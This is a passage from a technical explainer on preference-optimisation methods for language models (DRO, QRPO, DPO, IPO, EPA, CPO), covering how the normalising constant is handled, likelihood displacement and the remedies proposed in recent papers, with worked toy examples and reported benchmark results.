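Subtraction is impossible if each prompt has only one rated response. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method that Richemond and colleagues proposed for such data, keeps the constant and trains a second network, V(x), to predict it. The loss is

½ E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²],

where the average is over the prompts and responses in the dataset. Training adjusts the policy and the value network together. Both can start from any values, and neither has to be recalculated when the other changes.

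Richemond and colleagues prove that the pair (π*, V*), with V*(x) = β log Z(x), minimises this loss. This pair is the only minimiser if, for every prompt, the dataset's responses come from a distribution that covers exactly the responses the reference policy can produce.

The proof is short. At π* and V* every squared term is zero, and a sum of squares cannot be lower. Suppose another pair, π̃ and Ṽ, also makes every term zero. Then

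π̃(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / e^(Ṽ(x)/β)

for every response. The probabilities must add up to one, so e^(Ṽ(x)/β) has to equal Z(x), and π̃ is therefore π*. Noisy ratings do not change the result, since noise that averages zero raises the loss by the same amount for every policy.

DRO was designed for data with one response per prompt, which the coverage condition rules out. If nothing restricts V on such data, the value network can make the loss zero for any policy by setting V(x) to the score minus the current implicit reward. The table shows this for a policy that is still identical to the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero.

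| Prompt | Rated response | Score | V with zero loss | True β log Z, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Best answer | 2 | 2 | 1.027 |
| Sunset | Worst answer | 0 | 0 | 1.550 |

The loss is zero, but the policy has learned nothing about either answer. The fitted values are also in the wrong order, because they measure how good the rated responses were rather than how good a response each prompt allows.

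In practice, using the same network parameters for all prompts prevents this. If 50 users ask why the sky is blue in slightly different words, V gives nearly the same value to all 50 prompts, so we can tell from the scores which answers are better than usual. DRO thus compares responses across similar prompts. It can work with one rating per prompt, but only if similar prompts have similar constants and the value network does not memorise individual scores.

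Richemond and colleagues confirm the problem with a different argument in an appendix. For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of r(x,y) − r̂(x,y) over the dataset's responses to x. Putting this average into the loss leaves half the variance of r − r̂ within each prompt, and one observation is not enough to estimate a variance. With two observations, the estimate is half the squared difference between them, which is REBEL's loss up to a constant factor. A value function that is free to vary between prompts therefore adds nothing to REBEL when each prompt has two responses, so the gain has to come from sharing information between prompts.

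Errors in V matter more when β is small. If V is fixed at a wrong value, Richemond and colleagues bound the resulting error in any log-probability by

(2/β) max_y |(V^π(x) − V(x)) (1 − π(y|x)/μ(y|x))|,

where μ is the distribution of the dataset's responses, π is the policy that results from training with the fixed V, and V^π is the best value function for that policy. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in V can change a probability by a factor of up to e², or 7.4, if the second bracket is at most 1 in size. The bound is zero when the dataset's responses follow the policy's own probabilities. This agrees with the finding that reinforcement learning on fresh responses can tolerate a wrong constant.

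### How well DRO works

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO against KTO, which uses one reference point for a whole batch. They trained T5 models on UltraFeedback, a collection of scored model responses, and used Google's PaLM 2 to compare the results.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO preferred to the initial model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| DRO preferred to KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

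The standard deviations for the comparisons with KTO are 1.0 and 0.8 points, so chance does not explain DRO's lead. But the learned constant may not explain all of it, because DRO also learned from more detailed feedback. DRO used the full scores, whereas KTO needs thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, so Richemond and colleagues counted a score above the batch average as a thumbs up and anything else as a thumbs down.

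A better test of the constant keeps everything else in DRO the same. When Richemond and colleagues replaced the separate values for each prompt with a single value for each batch, the smaller model's win rate against the initial model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%. In a direct comparison, PaLM 2 preferred the version with separate values 54.9% of the time. These runs lasted 10,000 steps instead of the usual 40,000. Letting the constant vary between prompts helped, though the single-value version still improved on the initial model. Making the policy and the value function share one network reduced the win rate more, to 55.5%.

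The value network didn't appear to fit the scores so closely that the policy had nothing left to learn. Raising its learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0005, with the policy's rate unchanged, increased the win rate from 76.8% to 79.1%. But UltraFeedback contains several responses to each prompt, and the processed data may include more than one of them. If so, a value network that memorised each prompt's average score would still leave the differences between responses for the policy to learn. The experiments therefore don't show how DRO performs when every prompt has only one rating.

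### Estimating the constant from scored responses

If a dataset has several scored responses to each prompt, it may seem possible to estimate Z(x) without a second network. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, add up the terms of Z(x) for the responses in the dataset:

Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) e^(r(x,y_j)/β).

They then train the policy by minimising squared error, using β log Ẑ(x) in place of the true constant. The estimate is always too low unless the dataset contains every response the reference policy can produce. For the sky question with β = 1, scores for B and C alone give Ẑ = 0.815 + 1.478 = 2.293, while the true value is 2.793.

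The loss sets the policy's target probability for each scored response to π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Ẑ(x). These targets add up to one, as if no other responses were possible. In the example they are 0.356 for B and 0.644 for C, which leaves no probability for A.

This is tolerable when the dataset covers most of what the reference policy produces, but with long texts it never does. Suppose a prompt has four scored responses, each with a reference log-probability of −100, which is plausible for 100 tokens. With β = 1 and scores of −1, 0, 0 and 1, the estimated constant is −98.4, but the true constant is 0.5 if rewards for the reference policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution.

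| Score | Target log-ratio with the true constant | Target log-ratio with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | 97.4 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 98.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.4 |

Training with the true constant lowers the probability of the worst response and raises that of the best. If the estimate Ẑ(x) is used instead, training raises the probability of every response enormously, and the scores make little difference. With only one response per prompt, the score has no effect, because it appears in both the target and Ẑ(x) and cancels. The target probability is then one, so the method imitates every response, whether good or bad.

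If the responses came from the reference policy, the plain average of e^(r/β) is a better estimate of the constant. For four such responses with standard normal rewards and β = 1, its logarithm is on average only about 0.2 too low. At smaller β, the average again misses rare high rewards.

Faye and colleagues nevertheless report that, for Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o preferred their method's answers to DRO's in 89.5% of comparisons on held-out UltraFeedback prompts and 58.1% on AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from elsewhere. They also report that their policy stayed closer to the reference policy than DRO's did. The formula as printed suggests the opposite, so the software may rescale the probabilities in some way.

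Their ablations are inconclusive about how much the estimated constant contributes. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained Llama-3-8B model to a version trained only by imitation.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All responses to each prompt | 89.1% |
| 75% of the responses | 89.5% |
| 50% of the responses | 87.4% |
| 25% of the responses | 85.4% |
| All responses, no estimated constant | 87.0% |

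Faye and colleagues conclude that the method needs many responses per prompt. The decline below 75% fits that conclusion, but removing responses also leaves less training data. Omitting the constant lowered performance by about 2 points, a smaller drop than from keeping only a quarter of the responses.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, makes Z(x) computable by replacing the reward with one whose distribution is known. The new reward is the response's rank among responses from the reference policy:

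R_q(x,y) = the fraction of reference responses to x that score no higher than y.

A response that scores at least as high as 90% of the reference responses has a reward of 0.9. If scores vary continuously, the reference policy's own ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since 10% of its responses fall in the lowest tenth, 10% in the next tenth, and so on. This holds for every prompt. The sum over responses becomes a simple integral:

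Z = ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

No prompt appears in the formula, so one number serves for the whole dataset. The loss is again a squared error on a single response:

(R_q(x,y) − β log Z − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))².

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is 0.77. The optimal policy therefore makes a response more likely than the reference policy does only if the response ranks above the 77th percentile.

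| Percentile of the response | Optimal probability ÷ reference probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 50th | 0.07 |
| 77th | 1.0 |
| 90th | 3.7 |
| 100th | 10.0 |

The best 23% of the reference policy's responses end up with 90% of the probability. A smaller β raises the cut-off, to about the 95th percentile for β = 0.01 and the 99th for β = 0.001. Matrenok and colleagues describe the resulting policy as approximately equivalent to drawing 1/β + 1 responses and keeping the best, which is 11 responses at β = 0.1.

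A rank is much easier to estimate than Z(x), because an unusually high score counts as only one response above the others. With n reference responses, the standard deviation of an estimated rank is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.11 for 20 responses. Even one reference response gives a usable, if noisy, target. In their main chat experiments, Matrenok and colleagues used a single reference response per prompt on one dataset and three on the other.

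Replacing scores with ranks changes the objective. Ranks don't reflect how much better one response is than another, so an answer just above all the reference responses gets the same reward as one far above them. They also don't reflect the overall level of the scores, so they stay the same if every score for a prompt rises by 10. QRPO's reward is relative before training begins, because each response is ranked against others to the same prompt. Matrenok and colleagues nonetheless present QRPO as a method for absolute rewards, and its loss does use one response at a time.

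A developer can transform the ranks and still know the constant. For example, converting them to a standard normal distribution gives β log Z = 1/(2β) for every prompt. This restores larger gaps at the top of the scale, but it gives every prompt the same spread and cannot recover the original gaps. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that the logarithm of the rank worked slightly worse than the rank itself.

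### Scores with only a few values

The formula for Z fails when many responses share the same score, which always happens with stars. Suppose 20% of the reference responses to a prompt get three stars, 50% get four and 30% get five. Their ranks are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, which are not evenly spread. At β = 0.1, the correct value of β log Z is 0.89, compared with 0.77 from the formula, and it would differ for a prompt with a different mix of stars.

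Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the frequency of each score separately when there are fewer than ten possible scores. This requires enough rated reference responses for every prompt, but estimating the original Z(x) directly can need far more.

Ties can cause trouble even on scales with many values. Suppose that 80% of the reference programs for a hard coding problem pass no tests and the others all have different pass rates. A program that passes no tests scores at least as high as 80% of the reference programs, so its rank is 0.8. This is above the standard formula's constant of 0.77, so using that formula makes the failing program more likely. The correct constant for this problem is 0.84, which makes the program less likely.

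### How well QRPO works

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO. SimPO is a preference method that divides log-probabilities by length and uses no reference policy. They trained 225 models with each method and used separate validation data to choose the best settings. The chat scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, for training on two datasets. The coding scores are the average percentage of tests passed on LeetCode problems.

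| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | LeetCode (Llama 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO has the highest score or ties for it in every column. It leads DPO by more than 10 points for Llama on UltraFeedback, but there is no difference for Mistral on the same data. On LeetCode it leads DPO by 2.5 points, which is suggestive but not conclusive because the reported uncertainties are 1.0 point for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO. REBEL also uses the size of the scores but trails DPO in three of the four chat columns and on LeetCode, so keeping more of the information in a score does not guarantee a better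 model.

The chat results are weak evidence that the exact constant matters. Matrenok and colleagues obtained their best chat results with β = 0.0003, where the cut-off lies at about the 99.8th percentile. With a single reference response, the rank is either 0 or 1. For a rank of 0, the target log-ratio is about −3,300, which no realistic amount of training would reach, so the policy depends on when training stops. Matrenok and colleagues warn that models trained at small β improve quickly at first but can later deteriorate sharply, and they consider such settings unsuitable for training on many tasks at once.

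At β = 0.1, the method behaves more as the theory predicts. In one dataset of preferred and rejected responses, the average rank was 0.91 for the preferred responses and 0.45 for the rejected ones. Training made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, whereas DPO often makes both less likely because its loss depends only on the gap between them.

Training on scores also reduced length bias. The reward model in these experiments included a correction against favouring long answers. DPO and SimPO, which used only preferences derived from its scores, still produced policies whose implicit rewards rose with length. This effect was much weaker with QRPO and REBEL, which used the scores themselves. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that the correction is lost when scores are converted to preferences.

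All these experiments used an automatic scorer, either a reward model or a set of tests. QRPO needs one because it has to score the reference responses as well as the training response. Tests can score as many programs as a developer likes, so coding is a natural use for the method. A single human rating has no rank, because when a user gives an answer four stars, nobody knows how many stars that user would have given the reference policy's other answers.

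A developer could train a reward model on the human ratings and use it to score every response, but this brings back the separate model that DPO was meant to avoid. The developer could also ask the user to rate several reference responses. Those ratings would supply pairs from the same rater for the same prompt, so the constant would cancel without any ranks.

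## What is lost when the constant cancels?

The proof that DPO finds the optimal policy assumes that we know how often labellers would prefer any response to any other. A real dataset typically has only two responses to each prompt and one judgement comparing them. The difference matters because DPO's loss omits β log Z(x), which depends on every possible response, including those nobody has judged.

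### Comparing only A and B

Suppose labellers compare A and B, the two shorter answers to "Why is the sky blue?", many times and never see C. They prefer B 73.1% of the time, so DPO fits an implicit reward gap of 1. With β = 1, this means

log(π(B)/0.3) − log(π(A)/0.5) = 1, or π(B) = 0.6e × π(A) = 1.631 π(A).

Every policy with this ratio fits the comparisons equally well, whatever probability it gives to C.

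| Probabilities of A, B, C | DPO loss on the comparisons | Training objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.380, 0.620, 0 | 0.582 | 0.274 |
| 0.304, 0.496, 0.200 | 0.582 | 0.798 |
| 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 (optimal) | 0.582 | 1.027 |
| 0.038, 0.062, 0.900 | 0.582 | 0.704 |

The policy that never answers C scores worse than the untrained reference policy, which scores 0.700. Further votes on A and B could never reveal this, because the best probability for C depends on C's reward. If that reward were −2 instead of 2, the optimal probabilities for A, B and C would be 0.372, 0.607 and 0.020, and B would still be 1.631 times as likely as A.

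Knowing Z would be enough to find C's probability, even though nobody has judged C. Under the optimal policy, A and B together have probability (0.5 + 0.815)/Z. With Z = 2.793 this is 0.471, which leaves 0.529 for C. For a real language model, Z would give the total probability of all the unseen responses but not how it is divided among them.

Azar and colleagues give a similar example in an appendix using their own squared loss, so the problem isn't specific to the logistic curve. The reference policy is uniform over three responses, the data include only two of them, and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. Their uniqueness theorem therefore requires data that cover exactly the responses the reference policy can produce. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls the problem likelihood underdetermination. Adding the same amount to the log-probabilities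 of both responses leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

### Why a preferred response can become less likely

Although labellers prefer B to A, B's probability can fall far below its starting value of 0.3 without increasing the loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss decreases while the preferred responses become less likely on average. The paper considers this benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the toy case, a fall from 0.3 to 0.292 is exactly right, because the probability goes to C, which is a better answer.

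The loss doesn't determine C's probability, so the final value depends on the path training takes. If each response has its own parameter, DPO changes only the parameters of A and B, and C's probability ends at about 0.200, close to where it began. A neural network shares its parameters among all responses, so training on A and B can change C's probability a lot.

Razin and colleagues explain how this happens when each response is a single token. The network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, the unembedding, and the token's score is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The network then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to get the probabilities.

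A simplified version has only one number in each list. Suppose the unembeddings are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and training changes only the hidden embedding. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" has to increase the hidden embedding, because that lowers the score of "Never" twice as fast as the score of "No". But the increase also raises the score of "Yes".

| Increase in the hidden number | "Yes" | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (rejected) |
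|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.800 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.302 | 0.653 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.769 | 0.225 | 0.006 |

The odds of "No" against "Never" rise by a factor of e with each unit, which matches the labels, but the model comes to answer "Yes" instead of either. The effect is strongest when the two compared tokens have similar unembeddings, because subtracting one from the other removes what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with why either is a good answer.

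Because the loss depends on logarithms, removing a small amount of probability from an unlikely response changes the gap more than adding the same amount to a likely one. In their survey of DPO methods, Liu and colleagues report a gradient analysis that found DPO lowers the probability of disliked responses faster than it raises the probability of liked ones.

### Experiments on likelihood displacement

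Razin and colleagues tested the single-token case on prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
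|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Earlier researchers attributed displacement to training on many prompts, long responses, limited model capacity or the initial imitation stage. Here it occurred with one prompt and one-token responses, and Razin and colleagues found similar results without the imitation stage and with the squared loss of Azar and colleagues.

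For longer responses, they derive a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. Let s₊ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred response, and s₋ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

s₊ · s₋ − s₊ · s₊,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. They sorted the pairs of a dataset by this score, trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points of the ranking, and measured how the preferred responses' log-probabilities changed. On UltraFeedback, a higher-scoring group always led to a larger fall, while preferred responses in low-scoring groups became more likely. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls.

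In their most practical experiment, they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They had each model generate two responses to each request and labelled refusals as better than non-refusals. If both responses were refusals or neither was, a reward model picked the better one. In more than 70% of the pairs, both were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out requests. The data rewarded only refusing, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. When both responses are refusals, the loss only compares them with each other and does nothing to keep refusals likely as a group.

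Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general chat, where displacement may usually be harmless. An ordinary question has many good answers, so probability lost from one can easily move to another.

A later paper, *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), finds the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium trained for 1,000 passes through 100 human comparisons.

| Pass | Preferred log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
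|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

A fall of 61 divides the probability of a preferred response by more than 10^26. Developers usually train for one to three passes, so the last row shows the effect of continued training rather than a typical model. *ACPO* (2026) reports a milder case in a model that handles images and text, where the preferred responses' implicit reward rose at first, then declined markedly after step 1,000.

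### When preferences always go one way

A Bradley-Terry fit may not be unique if no chain of comparisons links some responses to the others, because the gap between the two groups can then take any value. Even when comparisons link every response, there may be no finite best fit. If B beats A in every comparison, the loss −log σ(u) keeps falling as the gap u between their scores grows, so no finite gap minimises it.

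In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford gave the general condition for the fitted gaps to be finite: for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other group. Suppose C beats B, B beats A and C beats A, once each. C has never lost, so the fitted gaps are infinite. One extra vote for A over C makes them finite, with B 0.42 above A and C 0.84 above A.

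Azar and colleagues argue that the KL penalty has no effect in DPO in the one-sided case. The optimal policy's odds of B over A contain the factor e^(u/β). If B always beats A, u is infinite, so the policy gives A a probability of zero however large β is. This would be excessive even if people truly agreed, because a large β is supposed to keep the policy near the reference policy.

The problem is worse when votes agree only because the sample is small. If 80% of people prefer B, three independent votes are unanimous 52% of the time. Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, which is always unanimous. In practice, the gaps stay finite because similar prompts share parameters and may have conflicting labels, and because developers stop training early.

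Conventional RLHF is less exposed, according to Azar and colleagues, because it trains a separate reward model. The rewards that best fit one-sided data would also be infinite, but developers regularise the reward model, so it fits the labels imperfectly and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty then works as intended. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

The proposed remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), uses a squared loss with a target of 0.5 for the implicit reward gap. This loss penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short of it. The table shows the winner's optimal probability when two responses start at 0.5 each and one always wins.

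| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 |

Azar and colleagues also trained small policies over three responses for 18,000 steps. When the data contained one vote per pair and a consistent order, DPO converged to always giving the winner at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when β was large. They also tested a response that never wins, but that result is harder to interpret because the dataset printed in the paper omits that response. These experiments don't use a language model, and they demonstrate the mathematics more than its practical importance.

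Like DPO, IPO doesn't determine the probability of unseen responses. If labellers compare only A and B and always prefer B, IPO with β = 1 requires π(B) = 0.6e^0.5 × π(A) = 0.989 π(A) but doesn't constrain π(C).

Near-certain preferences also make the Bradley-Terry model fragile when it predicts comparisons that nobody made. Under the model, the odds that i beats j equal the odds that i beats k times the odds that k beats j. In an example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024), k beats j 2% of the time. If i beats k 99.99% of the time, the model predicts that i beats j 99.5% of the time, but if i beats k 98.01% of the time, the prediction drops to 50.1%. An ordinary dataset could not reliably distinguish 99.99% from 98.01%.

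### An energy-based alternative

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, focus on the assumption that the Bradley-Terry fit is unique. They point out that if even one response never appears in the data, DPO's loss has several minimisers, of which only one is the optimal policy. Their alternative models the probability that a response beats all others at once:

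p(y|x) = e^(r(x,y)) / Σ_y′ e^(r(x,y′)),

where the sum covers every possible response. For A, B and C this gives 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. The negative reward plays the part of the energy, which is why machine-learning researchers call such models energy-based. β log Z(x) cancels here as it does in a ranking.

Their theorem says that this model always has a unique best fit, at which the implicit reward equals the true reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the policy is optimal. The fit is unique because the theorem assumes we know p(y|x), which is how often each response, including C, is the best of all. Bradley-Terry comparisons with the same coverage would also determine the policy. The model's denominator is again a sum over all responses, which is impossible to compute.

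Hong and colleagues approximate it with a loss called Energy Preference Alignment (EPA):

−log [e^(r̂(y_w)) / (e^(r̂(y_w)) + e^(r̂(y_l)) + Σ_j e^(r̂(y_j)))].

The y_j are responses to other prompts, so a question about the sky might be paired with an answer about cooking. Without them, the loss is the same as DPO's. They require no extra data collection and are almost certainly worse than the preferred response, so training on them gives the policy some information about regions that the comparisons don't constrain. In a preliminary test, DPO gave these mismatched responses implicit rewards not much lower than those of ordinary rejected responses.

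For the 2024 preprint, Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled win rate, %) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 8.16 | 6.44 |
| DPO | 17.43 | 7.55 |
| IPO | 12.97 | 7.31 |
| EPA, two mismatched responses | 19.20 | 7.71 |
| Mismatched responses only | 9.37 | 6.57 |
| DPO with a constant margin | 22.33 | 7.67 |
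| EPA with a constant margin | 23.00 | 7.68 |

EPA beats DPO, and mismatched responses help only alongside real rejected ones. But adding a constant margin between the two responses improves DPO more than switching to EPA does, and the two methods nearly tie when both use that margin. Hong and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its MT-Bench score, which makes the MT-Bench results a weaker test. Overall, the results support using easily obtained negative examples more than they support the uniqueness argument.

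### The claim of conditional equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, isolate a different assumption. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the optimal policy gives the preferred response of every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Since the optimal log-odds equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β, the condition is

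log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] > −[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/β.

The optimal policy can give the worse response a higher probability than the better one when the reference policy strongly favours the worse response or β is large. In the toy case with β = 10, it gives A a probability of 0.465 and C a probability of 0.227, although labellers prefer C to A 88.1% of the time. DPO training can likewise reduce the loss by making C more likely relative to A than it was under the reference policy, even if A remains more likely than C.

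That is a useful warning about what DPO's loss measures, but the theorem is a stronger claim. With β = 10 and votes that follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's expected loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of 2, which gives exactly the probabilities above, so the two methods agree even though the condition fails. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the algebra holds regardless of the condition. They argue that the objectives differ because DPO always pushes the preferred response up, towards infinite log-odds. This is true of a single one-sided label, but it is then true whether or not the condition holds.

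Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser, even if people's preferences don't follow that model. The effect Yang and colleagues identify therefore comes mostly from the objective the two methods share. A large penalty for moving away from a bad reference policy preserves some of that policy's bad preferences, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in RLHF too.

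They report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This number depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. Their mean reward difference divided by β is 0.20, so the mean difference is 0.02. If that were a Bradley-Terry reward difference, labellers would choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time. The reference policy's log-odds have a standard deviation of 46.69, much of which probably reflects differences in length.

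Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a reward for favouring preferred responses, which leads to a DPO loss with an extra margin for each pair. The margin as printed contains 1/π_ref for whole responses. For a response with a log-probability of −100, this term is about 10^43, so the software presumably rescales it. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 26.57% for CPO and 25.09% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, the win rates were 32.6% and 28.9%.

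For the more relevant test, Yang and colleagues made deliberately bad reference policies by training the model to imitate rejected responses from part of the data.

| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23 | 27.60 |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48 | 27.35 |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98 | 24.34 |

The last two columns are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. CPO does much better than DPO from a poor starting point. GPT-4.1, rather than the earlier GPT-4 model, judged these runs, and there is no DPO result with that judge and an unspoiled reference, so the table doesn't show how far DPO's win rate fell. Given how much a constant margin helped DPO in the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the margin may be useful for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

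### Comparing responses to different prompts

Even with complete comparison data, the implicit rewards would lack the β log Z(x) term, so these rewards can't rank responses to different prompts. The examples are the question about Australia's capital, the sky question, and the harder version of the sky question with every reward lowered by 3. All values use β = 1.

| Prompt | Reward of the best answer | log Z | Implicit reward |
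|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 2 | 1.910 | 0.090 |
| Sky | 2 | 1.027 | 0.973 |
| Harder sky question | −1 | −1.973 | 0.973 |

Suppose a developer keeps only the training responses with an implicit reward above 0.5. This filter discards "Canberra", a good answer that the reference policy already gave, and keeps a poor answer to the harder question. The same problem affects a system that declines to answer when its best response scores below a fixed threshold.

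A separately trained reward model doesn't automatically make scores comparable across prompts. If it learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, the data also leave the overall level of its scores for each prompt undetermined. The scores may still be roughly comparable because the network treats similar prompts alike, but the loss doesn't enforce this.

Many uses don't need a common scale. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Implicit rewards are therefore enough for picking the best of several responses to one prompt.

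Labellers can also compare each answer with a refusal, such as "I can't answer that", to the same prompt. If the refusal's reward is 0 on both sky questions, labellers would prefer C to the refusal 88.1% of the time on the original question and 26.9% on the harder one. Subtracting the refusal's implicit reward from every answer's would then put both prompts on the same scale. This requires a refusal to be equally good on every prompt, which is doubtful, since refusing an easy question is more annoying than refusing a hard one.

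### Which faults come from the cancellation

We can separate the causes by asking which faults would remain even if labellers compared every pair of responses to every prompt an unlimited number of times.

| Fault | Would it survive? | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen responses can have any probability | No | Sparse data, with no constant to fix the total |
| A few unanimous votes lead to infinite gaps | No, unless people truly agree | Too few votes per pair |
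| A single reward can't express circular preferences | Yes | Wrong preference model |
| The optimal policy favours the worse response | Yes | A large β or a poor reference policy |
| Implicit rewards aren't comparable across prompts | Yes | The cancellation |

Only the last fault comes from the cancellation alone. Displacement also requires sparse data, and its severity depends on how the network shares its parameters.

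### Remedies

More coverage directly addresses the shortage of data. In the toy case, comparing C with either A or B fixes all three probabilities. A language model has far too many possible responses to fix every probability this way, but choosing informative pairs can still help. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores. Training on human-labelled responses from a variety of other models also avoided displacement.

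Fresh samples show labellers which answers have gained probability. If C's probability wrongly rises to 0.9, then 18% of pairs drawn from the policy will contain C and one other answer, and votes on those pairs will lower it again. The samples have to be renewed during training. Razin and colleagues also used the model's own responses for their refusal data, but they generated them only once, before training, and the refusal rate still collapsed. A substitute that needs no new samples is to give more weight to stored pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. In tests by Hong and colleagues, this raised DPO's AlpacaEval score from 17.43% to 21.90% but barely changed its MT-Bench score.

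Another common remedy adds −log π(y_w|x) to the loss, so that the loss rises when the preferred response becomes less likely. In the refusal experiment this prevented the drop, though filtering raised refusal rates more. Adding the term resolves the ambiguity by treating unseen responses as bad. Among the policies that fit the comparisons of A and B, it favours the one that gives B a probability of 0.620 and C a probability of zero, which is the worst policy in the table if C is the best answer. Liu and colleagues cite research in which making preferred responses more likely did not reliably improve a model and sometimes harmed it.

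Other methods set a direction or target for each response separately. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) offers a family of losses that control whether each response's probability rises or falls. *ACPO* acts mostly on the rejected response, and the preferred response's implicit reward then rose by about 8.5 and stayed at that level. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty instead. QRPO, which trains on ranks, gives each response an absolute target because its normalising constant is known.

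Absolute targets are difficult to choose. B's probability should end at 0.292 if C's reward is 2, and at 0.607 if C's reward is −2. A developer who has only comparisons of A and B can't tell which target is right.
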